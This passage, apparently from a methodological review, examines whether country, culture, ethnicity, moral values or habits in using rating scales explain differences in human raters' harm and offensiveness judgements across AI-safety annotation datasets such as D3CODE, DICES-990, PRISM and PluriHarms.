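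A further problem with CulturalFrames is that each culture judged its own pictures. Raters born in the African-Islamic zone had about 13 times the odds of calling a picture stereotypical compared with raters born in the English-Speaking zone, and the reduction in rater variance was the largest of the eight datasets. Because the pictures differed between cultures, both results are weak evidence about the raters.

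### Differences between zones or between countries

The regressions include a baseline for each rater but not for each country, which could make the differences between zones look too certain. Leaving out country baselines is the same mistake as leaving out rater baselines. India and Singapore are in the same zone, yet Indian raters in D3CODE found the comments much more offensive than Singaporean raters did. If countries within a zone differ this much, the zone's average depends heavily on which countries the researchers included, and recruiting another 500 Indian raters wouldn't fix that.

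The clearest case is Severity, whose English-Speaking zone contains only the United States. The other three zones all scored 0.33 to 0.45 points higher and differed from each other by at most 0.12. The regression therefore mostly found that Americans were less upset by the harmful topics than people in the other seven countries. That is useful, but it gives little information about English-speaking countries in general.

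Saakyan and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on using zones. They replaced the zones with quadrants, and then with countries' exact scores on the two axes. For the exact scores, the table uses whichever of four versions fitted each dataset best, which makes the scores look slightly better than they should.

| Dataset | AIC change, zones added to demographics | AIC change, scores added | AIC change, quadrants added |
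|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | −179.88 | −112.07 | −194.06 |
| CulturalFrames | −41.19 | −29.23 | −10.12 |
| Severity | −40.95 | −41.90 | −38.54 |
| DICES-990 | −5.86 | −5.86 | −5.86 |
| CREHate | −5.12 | −3.62 | −4.83 |
| PRISM | −3.97 | +1.95 | +5.61 |
| NLPositionality | +3.62 | −3.06 | +0.69 |
| DIVE | +8.35 | +1.19 | +0.88 |

Adding culture improved the results on five datasets whichever measure of culture the team used, so these improvements don't depend on where Inglehart and Welzel drew the boundaries between zones. One of the five, DICES-990, was bound to give the same result with every measure because its raters come from only two countries. Zones, scores and quadrants all record whether a rater lives in India or the United States.

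### The two chatbot datasets

PRISM is the dataset that fails the check. Its improvement disappeared with both scores (p = 0.828) and quadrants (p = 0.942). The three zones where people gave clearly higher harm scores than English-Speaking raters were Confucian, Latin America and Protestant Europe, which are in very different parts of the map. So neither more secular values nor more emphasis on self-expression predicts a higher or lower rating. People born in different places scored their conversations differently, but the values on the map don't seem to be the reason.

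PRISM is the only one of the eight datasets in which women gave lower harm scores than men, by about 3 points. Perhaps women are more relaxed about chatbots than about images or hateful posts, but it's at least as likely that men and women brought up different subjects in their conversations. People born in Mexico and people born in Canada may have done so too.

DICES-990 avoids this problem because raters in India and the United States judged the same conversations. After adjustment for demographics, Indian raters had about six times the odds of calling a reply unsafe, although the 95% interval runs from 1.8 to 21. But all the Indian raters belonged to one ethnic category, which also included Asian Americans. Separating country from ethnicity therefore depends on comparing the Indian raters with the Asian raters in the United States, and these two groups had only 53 raters in total.

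With so few raters, even the effect of age is unstable. In this regression, raters in Gen X or older were much stricter than millennials, but Homan and colleagues, who had about twice as many raters, found the opposite. The difference between India and the United States might also change with a new group of raters. Even if it didn't, it would cover only two countries, and no other dataset records the age, gender and ethnicity of raters from several countries who judged the same chatbot conversations.

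## The view that individuals differ more than groups do

Cultural zones improved predictions for most of the eight datasets but left most of the differences between raters unexplained. Even in D3CODE, where the improvement was clearest, they reduced the rater variance by less than 5%. Some researchers conclude that any group label, whether national or demographic, poorly predicts how a particular person will rate. Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues made a similar point before today's chatbots, in a 2018 study of crowdsourced ratings titled *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*.

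### How much of the variation comes from individuals

Davani and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in D3CODE's ratings of online comments came from each source:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Consistent differences between individuals | 39.5% |
| Country | 2.9% |
| Region | 0.7% |
| Everything else, including differences between comments | 56.9% |

Two people from the same country therefore differ in strictness almost as much as two people from different regions. The variance in strictness is 39.5 within a country and 39.5 + 2.9 + 0.7 = 43.1 across the whole dataset. The typical gap between two people scales with the square root of the variance, so it is only about 4% larger for people from different regions than for people from the same country.

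The 39.5% includes anything that makes a person consistently stricter or more lenient than others in their country. That covers values and temperament, but also a poor grasp of English slang and a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. It also includes the effects of age and gender, which explain very little of it, and of ethnicity, on which D3CODE has no data.

The requirement for good English may also have made countries look more alike than they are, because a fluent English speaker in Vietnam may have more in common with a New Zealander than most Vietnamese people do.

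### Moral values and offensive comments

If individuals matter more than groups, the next question is what makes them differ. Davani and colleagues looked for an answer in moral foundations theory, which holds that people everywhere share a few basic moral concerns but give them different weight. After rating the comments, each participant responded to 36 statements and received a score from 1 to 5 on six concerns:

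| Moral foundation | What a high scorer cares about |
|---|---|
| Care | Protecting others from emotional and physical harm |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes |
| Proportionality | Rewards that match merit or contribution |
| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group and competing with others |
| Authority | Respecting legitimate authorities and defending tradition |
| Purity | Avoiding contamination of the body or spirit |

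The team then used mediation analysis to test whether any of these concerns explained part of the difference between regions. All six scores varied by region, but only Care and Purity had significant mediating effects. In absolute value, these were 0.034 for Care (p < 0.001) and 0.007 for Purity (p = 0.004); the signs depend on which region is used as the comparison. Both effects are small compared with the 0.39-point gap between the strictest and most lenient regions.

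People in every region tend to score high on Care, so it can't explain much of the difference in ratings between regions. Purity scores vary more by region but have a weaker relationship with the ratings, which also limits how much of the difference they can explain.

The relationship also varied by region. In the Arab Culture region, people who scored higher on Care found the comments more offensive, while in the Sinosphere they found them less offensive. Davani and colleagues attribute the reversal to the 176 raters from China, who were unusually lenient and mostly aged 30 to 50. Without them, the mediating effects rose to 0.043 for Care and 0.015 for Purity. But if the reversal is real, a developer would need to know where a person lives to interpret their Care score.

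To compare personal values with national ones, the team split each rater's score into two parts:

rater's Care score = average Care score in the rater's country + rater's deviation from that average

For example, someone who scores 4.5 in a country with an average of 4.0 has a deviation of 0.5. The table shows how much the offensiveness rating changes with each extra point:

| Value | Country average | Personal deviation |
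|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.27 (p = 0.087) | 0.14 (p < 0.001) |
| Purity | 0.05 (p = 0.530) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |

Only the personal deviations were significant, and Davani and colleagues conclude that ratings depend mainly on people's own values rather than their country's norms. The results don't really support this, because the estimate for a country's average Care score is nearly twice the estimate for personal deviation. The country estimate falls short of significance because the dataset has thousands of people but only 21 countries. Its 95% interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −0.04 to 0.58, so the country average could have no effect or an effect four times as large as the personal one.

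Moral values also explain only a small part of the differences between individuals. Given the overall spread of the ratings, raters' strictness typically varies by about 0.8 points on the five-point scale, but an extra point of Care is associated with a difference of only 0.14 points. There is good evidence that individuals differ a lot, but much less evidence that their moral values, at least as this questionnaire measures them, are the reason.

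### Which characteristics predict ratings on their own

Maurer and colleagues compared many more characteristics at once. They analysed four collections of English comments and considered up to 5,264 possible effects in a single model, including effects of who the raters were, what kinds of words the comments contained, and combinations of the two.

With so many candidate effects, an ordinary regression would produce many spurious ones. The team used a Bayesian model with a "horseshoe prior", which assumes that most effects are close to zero. It pulls small or uncertain estimates strongly towards zero but leaves large, well-supported ones mostly unchanged. An effect "survived" if its 90% interval still excluded zero.

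| Dataset | What people rated | Rater characteristics that survived alone |
|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | Reddit comments, for offensiveness | None |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Social media comments, for hate speech | None |
| D3CODE | Online comments, for offensiveness | Care, in both halves of the raters |
| CTDP | Social media comments, for toxicity | Whether they were fine with seeing the comment and whether they wanted it removed, in all three samples |

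The CTDP result is less informative than it looks, because someone who wants a comment removed will usually also call it toxic. These answers are close to a second rating of the same comment, so we can learn little from them about what kind of person objects to it.

Maurer and colleagues did find group differences when they looked at combinations of factors. In POPQUORN, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. In Measuring Hate Speech, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Neither age nor ideology showed an effect on its own, perhaps because these opposite patterns cancelled out.

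Country effects appeared in both random halves of D3CODE's raters only in combination with other factors, such as a particular socio-economic status for raters from Egypt or caring about equality for raters from China. About 40% of the effects found in both halves combined a rater characteristic with the comment's wording. One of these suggests that women were stricter than men about comments containing slurs related to prostitution.

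About half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves of the data. Maurer and colleagues take the rest as a sign of variation within groups, but chance could produce the same result. Suppose every effect is real and has a 70% chance of being detected in each half. Then 49% of the effects would appear in both halves and 91% would appear in at least one, so only 54% of the detected effects would appear in both.

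The method is also deliberately conservative, which makes a country's effect hard to detect. The model includes each country alongside its region, its people's moral scores and many combinations that contain the same information, so it can spread one real difference over several terms and then shrink them all. Finding no country effects is therefore weak evidence that country doesn't matter. It is also compatible with the finding by Saakyan and colleagues that a few broad cultural zones improve predictions of the same ratings.

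### Rater traits and harmful prompts

Social media comments may be a poor guide to how people judge chatbots. *PluriHarms* is closer to that subject, although its 100 raters judged prompts rather than replies. They imagined that someone had sent each prompt to a chatbot and received a helpful, accurate answer, then rated the potential harm from 0 to 100. A language model had written the prompts in versions ranging from harmless to clearly dangerous, and the team selected 150, mostly borderline ones. The raters all lived in the United States, and each rated all 150 prompts.

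The team collected far more information about its raters than most safety studies do. It used ten demographic characteristics, including political views, religion and experience of abuse online, and asked another 60 questions about morals, values, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI. It then compared how much of the variation in ratings different kinds of information explained:

| Information in the model | Variation explained |
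|---|---|
| Rater traits | 2.3% |
| Rater traits and their combinations | 6.9% |
| Features of the prompts | 27.3% |

Men, liberals and people with more education gave lower harm ratings, while heavy users of social media and people who had experienced online abuse gave higher ones. Ethnicity on its own didn't predict ratings, but it affected how strongly people reacted to some kinds of prompt, such as those involving harm to children. The analysis grouped all non-White raters together, so if Black raters were stricter than White raters and Asian raters were more lenient, the differences could have cancelled out.

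*PluriHarms* argues that 2.3% is a real signal, and that it had to be small because most of the variation came from the prompts. The second point is fair, because a set of prompts that runs from harmless to extreme will always make content look more important than the raters.

The first is less convincing because there were only 100 raters. By chance, thirteen traits unrelated to harm would account for about 13% of the differences between 100 people's average ratings. If those differences made up a fifth of all the variation, chance alone would account for about 2.6% of the total. The model also included a separate baseline for each prompt but not for each rater, so the effects of education and gender are probably less certain than they appear.

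### Predicting a person from their past ratings

A person's own ratings predict their future ratings much better than these traits do. The *PluriHarms* team gave language models 100 of a person's ratings and asked them to predict the other 50. GPT-4.1 was off by about 20 points out of 100 on average, compared with 25 when it received the average ratings of the whole pool and 23 when it received a written summary of the person's apparent values, based on the same 100 ratings. The summary therefore lost some useful information. Part of the improvement may come from learning how a person uses the scale. Someone who never gives more than 60 is easier to predict once a model has examples of their ratings, whatever their values are.

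In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared personal history with demographics. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight language model, on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States. The ratings covered the intimacy and sentiment of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, and the safety of the chatbot conversations in DICES-350.

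The model had to predict how a particular person would rate a text. One version received only the text. A second also received the person's age, gender, race and education. A third received the text and an identification number that linked the person to their other ratings, and a fourth received all of this information.

On new texts rated by people in the training data, demographics improved the predictions for all five tasks, but identification numbers improved them far more. Using both was not substantially better than using the numbers alone. The team then tested the model on people outside the training data, whose identification numbers were no help because they had no rating history. Demographics could still have improved these predictions if people with similar demographics rated alike, but the improvement was negligible.

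To find out why demographics had helped with familiar people, Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters who had a unique combination of characteristics with raters who shared theirs with many others. Demographics helped most with the unique raters and had no consistent benefit for the rest. The model had mostly learned to recognise individuals by their characteristics. If a dataset contains only one Latina aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, for example, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would.

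This is the best evidence for the view, because it includes chatbot safety and tests predictions about new people. Two other results agree with it. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski and others added separate components for demographic groups to a model of individual raters and found no significant improvement. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), Xu, Derricks and colleagues measured how strongly demographics were associated with ratings in five datasets and found the weakest association in DICES-350.

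However, DICES-350 has only 104 usable raters, and the model trained on only some of them. That may be too few to learn how young Black women, for example, differ from everyone else. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a conflicting 2023 study by Fleisig and others, in which demographics predicted individual ratings better than identification numbers did. They suggest that the choice of dataset or model might explain the difference. Because all their raters were in the United States, their results can't show whether knowing a rater's country would have improved the predictions.

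When a person has no past ratings, other personal information may be a partial substitute. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, using a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. A model predicted 71.4% of verdicts correctly using five of a commenter's earlier comments about similar situations, compared with 67.1% using five random comments. But about 70% of all verdicts favoured the poster, so always guessing that verdict would have been nearly as accurate as the better result. Selecting comments that revealed demographics, experiences, attitudes or relationships worked no better than drawing on everything the person had written.

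### Individual differences that aren't differences in values

Some individual disagreement comes from misunderstanding the task. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the rules that each rater in DICES-350 seemed to follow. A language model first recorded which features from a list, such as a chatbot changing the subject, appeared in each conversation. The team then fitted a short set of rules to each rater's verdicts, with a conversation counted as unsafe if it met any one rule. They compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels.

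Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot's reply was fine. They had misread the instructions, which asked about the reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't clearly cover these cases.

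A rater who misreads the instructions every time will look strict, so a large rater variance can exaggerate how much people's views of harm differ. Clearer instructions could remove some of that variance without changing anyone's views. Oesterling and colleagues also kept the 19 raters whom the DICES team had excluded as unreliable, so some of the reconstructed rules may describe careless answers.

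Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether raters disagree because an instruction is unclear or because their values differ. The Nigerian and Indian raters in DIASAFETY-CC also objected when a chatbot politely ignored a user's prejudice, and the researchers suggested a cultural explanation. A developer who writes a rule that changing the subject is acceptable will get more consistent ratings, but only by overruling the people who object.

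### Why developers still recruit by group

A developer could accept all this evidence and still have good reasons to recruit by country, age or ethnicity. One reason is that measuring individual differences takes time and effort. D3CODE's participants gave almost as many answers about their values as they gave ratings. The main session for *PluriHarms* took a median of 65 minutes.

New raters also have no past ratings. A developer could ask them for some trial ratings, and *PluriHarms* found that when only 10 or 20 examples were available, choosing those most similar to the new prompt improved the predictions. But developers usually collect ratings to find out how users will react, and most users will never rate anything. A company that launches a chatbot in Indonesia will know which country its users live in long before it knows how much each of them cares about purity.

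Small group differences can also matter more than large individual ones once a developer combines many ratings. Suppose a company averages the ratings of 100 people from one country. Strict and lenient individuals mostly cancel out. Using D3CODE's shares, the individual part of the variance falls from 39.5 to about 0.4, while the part due to country and region stays at 3.6 because all the raters come from the same place. The two parts are equal with about 11 raters. In a larger pool, the choice of country affects average strictness more than the choice of individuals does, and adding people from the same country does not reduce the country's effect.

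Some group differences are also predictable from the content. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the group that online content targeted with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Asians as less toxic than Asian raters did, but they rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. An average over all content would hide much of these differences.

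Oesterling and colleagues found similar differences in DICES-350 when they fitted rules to each group's majority verdict. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, and raters with a college education objected while those with a high school education or less did not. The team picked out these two conversations afterwards, so they don't show how large the differences are. But for most of the groups, the rules identified some conversations that the group considered unsafe and the overall majority considered safe. Labels based on a majority vote would have left out those objections.

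## Whether the differences between countries are differences of culture

Individual raters differ far more than countries do, but studies repeatedly find gaps between countries. Raters in Egypt found the online comments in D3CODE more offensive than raters in China did, and raters in India judged the same chatbot conversations more strictly than raters in the United States did. Supporters of recruiting by country usually attribute these gaps to culture. That explanation would be wrong if the gaps came from ethnicity, if a rater's country were a poor guide to their norms, or if the gaps came from who signed up and how they used the rating scale.

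### Ethnicity and culture in the same raters

DIVE should be well suited to separating ethnicity from culture because its raters were born in 50 countries and recruited in similar numbers from five ethnic groups. Cultural zones had predictive power on their own but lost it when Saakyan and colleagues added them to a model with age, gender and ethnicity. The same happened with value quadrants and exact scores on the Inglehart-Welzel map, so the result doesn't depend on which of the three measures of culture they used.

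One reading is that ethnicity had already captured the effect of culture. All DIVE's raters lived in Britain or the United States, where people born in Nigeria will usually tick "Black" and those born in Mexico will usually tick "Latinx". If Nigerian norms make a rater stricter, much of that strictness will appear as an effect of being Black in a model that includes ethnicity. The other reading is that culture had no separate effect. Black raters may be stricter because of racism they have experienced in Britain or the United States, wherever they were born. Birthplace would then predict ratings only because it correlates with ethnicity.

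It is hard to separate these readings with a regression, because the effect of culture can be estimated only from raters whose ethnicity doesn't fully predict their zone, such as Black raters born in London. Statisticians call this overlap between ethnicity and zone collinearity. If ethnicity accounted for 80% of the variation in zone membership, only 20% would remain for estimating the zone's own effect, and the standard error would be 1/√0.20, or about 2.2, times as large as it would be without the overlap. DIVE's 593 raters would then provide about as much information on that effect as 120 raters whose ethnicity and zone were unrelated.

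Without demographics in the model, adding seven zone terms gave almost the same chi-square in both datasets, 21.52 in DIVE and 21.26 in PRISM. With demographics already included, the published results imply a chi-square of about 5.7 in DIVE and 18.0 in PRISM, compared with an average of 7 for seven terms with no predictive value. The ethnic mix probably explains the difference between the datasets. About two thirds of PRISM's raters were White, so many of its comparisons between zones were between White people born in different parts of the world, and ethnicity can't explain differences in their ratings. Birthplace can therefore predict ratings apart from ethnicity, although that doesn't settle which reading of DIVE is right.

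The same published figures imply that adding demographics to DIVE's model with zones lowers the AIC by about 29, whereas adding zones to the model with demographics raises it by about 8. These results favour demographics over zones, but they don't isolate the effect of ethnicity, because the demographics also include gender, which has a clear effect in DIVE and which zones can't stand in for. A fairer test would compare ethnicity alone with zones.

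The overlap is worse in DICES-990, where every rater in India was Asian. The model assumes that the gap between Asian raters and others would be the same in India as in the United States, so any remaining difference between Indian raters and Asian Americans counts as an effect of country. Few raters in the United States were South Asian, so most of those Asian Americans probably had family from elsewhere in Asia. The two groups would therefore differ in ancestry as well as country, even though both are categorized as Asian.

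Homan and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. South Asian raters appeared unusually strict about the DICES-350 conversations, but the raters' country had changed along with the conversations. They argue that unbalanced data can't explain such differences because multilevel models account for imbalance. These models do account for unequal group sizes, but no model can separate the effect of country from the effect of the conversations when the two changed together.

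To separate ethnicity from country, researchers need people who share one but not the other. Suppose a team has four groups judge the same images: people of Pakistani descent living in Lahore, people who moved from Lahore to Leeds as adults, people of Pakistani descent born in Leeds, and White people from Leeds. The migrants should rate like the people in Lahore if norms learned in Pakistan matter most, and like the British-born Pakistanis if life as an ethnic minority in Britain matters most. People who emigrate may have been unusual before they left, so the team would also want to know when and why they moved. It would need several such pairs of countries, because Pakistan and Britain might be a special case.

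### Birthplace, residence and nationality

Even with ethnicity out of the way, a country is only a proxy for norms, and many raters have a choice of countries. Saakyan and colleagues compared the options by assigning zones in different ways and measuring the improvement over a model with neither culture nor demographics:

| Dataset | Country that sets the zone | Chi-square | Terms added | p-value | AIC change |
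|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Birth | 21.26 | 7 | 0.003 | −7.26 |
| PRISM | Residence | 16.12 | 6 | 0.013 | −4.12 |
| DIVE | Birth | 21.52 | 7 | 0.003 | −7.52 |
| DIVE | Nationality | 8.98 | 8 | 0.344 | +7.02 |
| NLPositionality | Longest residence | 5.63 | 5 | 0.344 | +4.37 |
| NLPositionality | Residence | 2.86 | 4 | 0.581 | +5.14 |

Birthplace fits best in PRISM and DIVE. In PRISM it fits modestly better than residence, and either would have led a researcher to conclude that zones predict ratings, but in DIVE a researcher who had recorded only nationality would have found no effect of culture. Saakyan and colleagues also count NLPositionality as support for using the country of longest residence, but there both options fitted worse than leaving culture out.

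Birthplace may predict ratings better than nationality because people learn norms as children and keep them after they change passports. Another possible reason is that birthplace follows ethnicity more closely than nationality does. A woman born in Lagos who becomes a British citizen, for example, changes her nationality but not her ethnicity. Birthplace stopped predicting DIVE's ratings once the model included demographics, so its link to ethnicity may explain why it predicted them better than nationality did. Researchers could test the role of childhood norms by asking people how old they were when they moved. If those norms matter, somebody who moved at 4 should rate more like the locals than somebody of the same ethnicity who moved at 24.

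### Whether the values on the map predict ratings

Cultural zones reflect religion, economics and history as well as values, so a difference between zones could come from any of these. Countries' scores on the map's two axes provide a more direct test. If secular or self-expressive values change how people judge harm, the scores should predict ratings.

In PRISM, countries' scores on the two cultural axes did not predict ratings. Saakyan and colleagues tested each axis alone, both together, and both with an interaction, and the p-values ranged from 0.65 to 0.90, even without demographics in the model. The pattern was reversed for hate speech ratings in CREHate, where the two scores together predicted the ratings (p = 0.001) but cultural zones alone did not (p = 0.203). One explanation specific to CREHate is that its zones group Singapore with South Africa, although raters from the two countries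 behaved differently.

D3CODE falls in between. The best combination of scores on the two axes gave a chi-square of about 126, compared with about 206 for zones, so the axes captured roughly three fifths of the improvement that zones gave. The rest came from something else that countries in a zone share, which could be religion, the kind of English taught in schools, or the kind of person who joins a rating platform there.

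The number of countries matters a lot in these tests because everyone from one country gets the same scores. DICES-990 has two countries. Its Indian raters come from a more traditional society than its American raters, but the two countries differ in many other ways, and the data support any of those differences as an explanation equally well. CREHate has five countries and Severity has eight. With so few countries, many national characteristics would line up with the ratings by chance.

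PRISM and DIVE cover by far the most birthplaces, with 69 and 50 countries before exclusions, and in both, the scores added nothing once the model included demographics. The best evidence for values comes from D3CODE's 20 usable countries, but the lack of a baseline for each country makes that result look more certain than it is. So researchers have fairly good evidence that where people come from can affect their ratings, but much weaker evidence that the values on this map are the reason.

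Davani and colleagues tried a different set of national scores with D3CODE, the six dimensions of Geert Hofstede:

| Dimension | Countries that score high tend to | Coefficient for offensiveness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term orientation | Put tradition and the present before the future | 8.57 | < 0.001 |
| Individualism | Expect people to look after themselves | 4.80 | 0.009 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Dislike ambiguity | 3.83 | < 0.001 |
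| Femininity | Have overlapping roles for men and women | 2.73 | 0.026 |
| Power distance | Accept unequal power | Not significant | – |
| Indulgence | Let people follow their desires | Not significant | – |

Raters in countries that scored higher on the first four dimensions found the comments more offensive. Hofstede's scores usually run to about 100, so the coefficients can't be points on the five-point scale for each Hofstede point, and only their direction is easy to interpret. For individualism, even the direction is puzzling. Davani and colleagues also scored countries on their cultural similarity to the United States, one of the most individualist countries on Hofstede's index, and raters in the more similar countries tended to be more lenient. Perhaps individualism has a different effect once other dimensions are held constant, but with 21 countries and six overlapping dimensions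 it's hard to be sure.

The similarity result also depends on whether China is included. With China, a one-point rise in similarity went with a drop of 0.96 in offensiveness, which wasn't significant (p = 0.18). Without China, the drop was 1.54 and significant (p = 0.005). The interpretation of femininity also conflicts with Hofstede's scheme. In their discussion, Davani and colleagues describe the stricter countries as having more differentiation between gender roles, which in that scheme is a feature of masculine cultures.

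### National averages and the people behind them

Critics of the map object that a country isn't one culture. Saakyan and colleagues accept much of this. They note that the map misses regional differences within countries, that the World Values Survey doesn't cover every country and that some of its data are out of date. They also warn that two countries can fall in the same quadrant and still differ a lot, as Confucian and Orthodox European countries do.

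Differences within a country can easily be larger than the gap between national averages. Suppose people rate their tolerance of blasphemy from 1 to 10, and the average is 5.0 in one country and 5.5 in another, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in both. If we pick one person at random from each country, the person from the less tolerant country will be more tolerant about 44% of the time, so the national averages are a poor guide to either person's views.

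National averages still have a reasonable defence. With 1,000 people surveyed in each country, the half-point gap in this example would be more than four times its standard error, so it would reflect a real difference between the countries, even though it is nearly useless for judging one resident. A country's prevailing norms can also affect people who reject them. An atheist in a devout country knows which jokes will cause trouble, and may call such a joke harmful for that reason. On this view, culture is partly what people expect from those around them, and an average may capture that better than their private opinions do. Saakyan and colleagues defend using countries on more practical grounds, as "a necessary pragmatic starting point". They prefer the World Values Survey to Hofstede's scores because nobody has updated Hofstede's scores with comparable new rounds across countries.

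A harder problem for the defence is that survey answers from different countries may not mean the same thing. The psychologist Thomas Talhelm and three co-authors discuss the case of collectivism, the most widely studied cultural difference, in *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course* (2026), an article on Research Communities by Springer Nature. A review of 76 studies found no reliable difference in surveyed collectivism between East Asia and the West. In one pair of studies, Chinese participants valued independence as much as Americans did in the first study and more in the second.

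Researchers had two explanations for such results. One was that people in some cultures agree with more survey statements, even contradictory ones. The other was that people compare themselves with those around them, so an American who looks after her parents may call herself collectivist because her neighbours don't look after theirs. Talhelm and colleagues accept that evidence supports both explanations, but they attribute the results to surveys measuring general warmth instead of duties in close relationships. They report that a scale based on duties captures differences between cultures much better.

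Their findings concern collectivism, not the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map, and the World Values Survey includes questions about many specific matters, such as divorce and religion. But the findings suggest that when a value score fails to predict safety ratings, as in PRISM, this does not necessarily mean that values have no effect, because the survey may have measured the wrong ones.

A better test would ask raters about their own values. D3CODE did this for moral values, and Maurer and colleagues found that a rater's concern for protecting others predicted ratings on its own, while country did not. For the dataset behind *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), all 924 participants, from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, completed two questionnaires, one based on Hofstede's work and one on that of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They also made 6,402 judgements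 about particular questions, each time giving their own view and the one they thought their community would take. Researchers can therefore compare a person's values with the norms that person believes their community holds.

This design could settle whether values explain the gaps between countries in safety ratings. Raters in at least 30 countries would judge the same chatbot replies, answer a values questionnaire and estimate how their neighbours would judge each reply. If personal values explain the gaps, adding the questionnaire answers to the statistical model should shrink them. If perceived norms explain them, adding the estimates for neighbours should shrink them more. If neither explains them, something else probably does, possibly how the researchers collected the ratings.

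### English and online recruitment

Davani and colleagues recruited all of D3CODE's raters through the same platform, so differences between platforms can't explain its differences between countries, as they could in CREHate. But the raters had to know English, which probably favored educated people more in Egypt than in New Zealand.

This selection may instead have understated the gap. In *PluriHarms*, whose raters all lived in the United States, people with more education gave lower harm ratings. If the same is true in Egypt, the English requirement made the Egyptian raters more lenient than Egyptians in general, and the real gap between Egypt and New Zealand is larger than the one in D3CODE. Nobody knows whether it is true in Egypt, and the education effect was hard to detect even among Americans in DICES.

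Imperfect English could also change ratings directly. A rater who misses a joke may take an insult literally, and one who doesn't know a slur may let it pass. D3CODE let raters answer "I don't understand this message", but this is a weak check on the problem. Davani and colleagues found that women and people over 50 chose that answer more often than men and younger people. Raters in Oceania and North America, both mainly English-speaking regions, reported more trouble understanding the comments than raters elsewhere. This may be partly because those two pools had the highest shares of women, and Oceania's was also the oldest.

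Maurer and colleagues found another sign that language could matter. In their model of D3CODE, Egyptian raters responded to longer comments differently from other raters. The difference could come from reading in a second language or from what the longer comments were about. A difference in how Egyptian raters responded to abusive words appeared in only one random half of the raters, so the Egyptian results are not very stable.

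### The raters from China

In D3CODE, raters from China gave the lowest average offensiveness score of any country, below 0.6. They were also mostly middle-aged, and only 14% were under 30, compared with about half of the other raters in the Sinosphere region. Davani and colleagues say that the low scores could reflect Chinese norms or the particular people in this pool.

By a rough estimate, the mix of raters could explain part of the gap between China and the rest of the region. The whole region averaged 0.80, so raters from Japan, South Korea and Vietnam must have averaged about 0.9 or more, at least 0.3 above China. In the Confucian zone, Saakyan and colleagues estimated that raters over 50 scored comments 0.34 points lower than raters under 30. If everyone over 30 was that much more lenient, the difference in age would account for about 0.12 points of the gap. Women in the zone scored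 comments 0.28 points lower than men, and the Chinese pool had more women (63%, against 38% in the rest of the region), which would account for another 0.07 points.

Together that is about 0.19 points, more than half of the smallest possible gap. The estimate is generous, and it's partly circular because the Chinese raters helped to produce the age and gender figures. Still, much of the apparent Chinese leniency could disappear with a better-balanced pool. China also makes the Sinosphere look more lenient than it otherwise would. Without China, the region would no longer share last place with Oceania, whose average was 0.80. The overall differences between regions remained significant when Davani and colleagues left China out.

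### National habits in using a rating scale

People also differ in how they use rating scales, whatever the question. Some avoid the ends of the scale, and others agree with almost any statement. If these habits vary by country, two people from different countries who have the same opinion of a comment can give it different scores.

The clearest demonstration comes from ratings of music rather than safety. Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, asked 361 people in Argentina, Italy and Japan to rate AI-generated clips on 12 five-point scales, such as how sweet, bitter, happy or frightening each clip sounded. Japanese participants gave an average rating of 2.69, against 1.98 in Argentina and 1.97 in Italy. They chose the lowest or highest option 26% of the time, while the other two groups did so nearly half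 the time. The Japanese ratings were higher for both pleasant and unpleasant emotions, which suggests that the difference reflects how participants habitually use rating scales more than what they thought of the music.

The team then standardised the ratings by subtracting each person's average and dividing by the spread of that person's answers. The F statistic for country fell from 436 to 0.002. This fall was inevitable, because giving everyone the same average removes every difference in level between countries, whether it came from habit or from what people heard. Listeners in different countries still disagreed about which clips had which qualities, by about as much as before. For example, listeners in Italy and Japan tended to call rough, dissonant clips sour, while listeners in Argentina called them bitter.

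Most of the safety findings about countries concern how high the ratings are on average, and differences in how people use the rating scale can produce the same results. In D3CODE, the Arab Culture region had both the highest average and the widest spread of ratings. People there may have found more comments extremely offensive, or they may have been readier to choose the top of the scale. The harmless control comments would identify people who rate everything high, but not those who rate every mildly rude comment as extremely offensive.

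Yes-or-no questions don't solve the problem. In DICES-990, a "Yes" to any of 24 safety questions makes the verdict unsafe, so a slight tendency to say yes adds up. Suppose a rater has a 1% chance of answering "Yes" to each question for no good reason. If these errors are independent, the rater will call 1 − 0.99²⁴, or 21%, of harmless conversations unsafe. With a 4% chance, the figure is 62%. The odds of an unsafe verdict are then about six times as high as with a 1% chance, which matches the estimated gap between India and the United States. There is no evidence that Indian raters had this habit, but the design can't rule it out. Counting the "Yes" answers behind each unsafe verdict would be an easy first check.

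A habit of giving high ratings is a poor explanation when countries rank items in a different order. In Severity, one type of harm ranked 45 places higher in one country than in another, which a preference for high numbers can't explain. Such a habit is also a poor explanation for the differences between North America and Western Europe in D3CODE, where the two regions had similar average ratings but disagreed about particular comments.

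### Giving raters a definition

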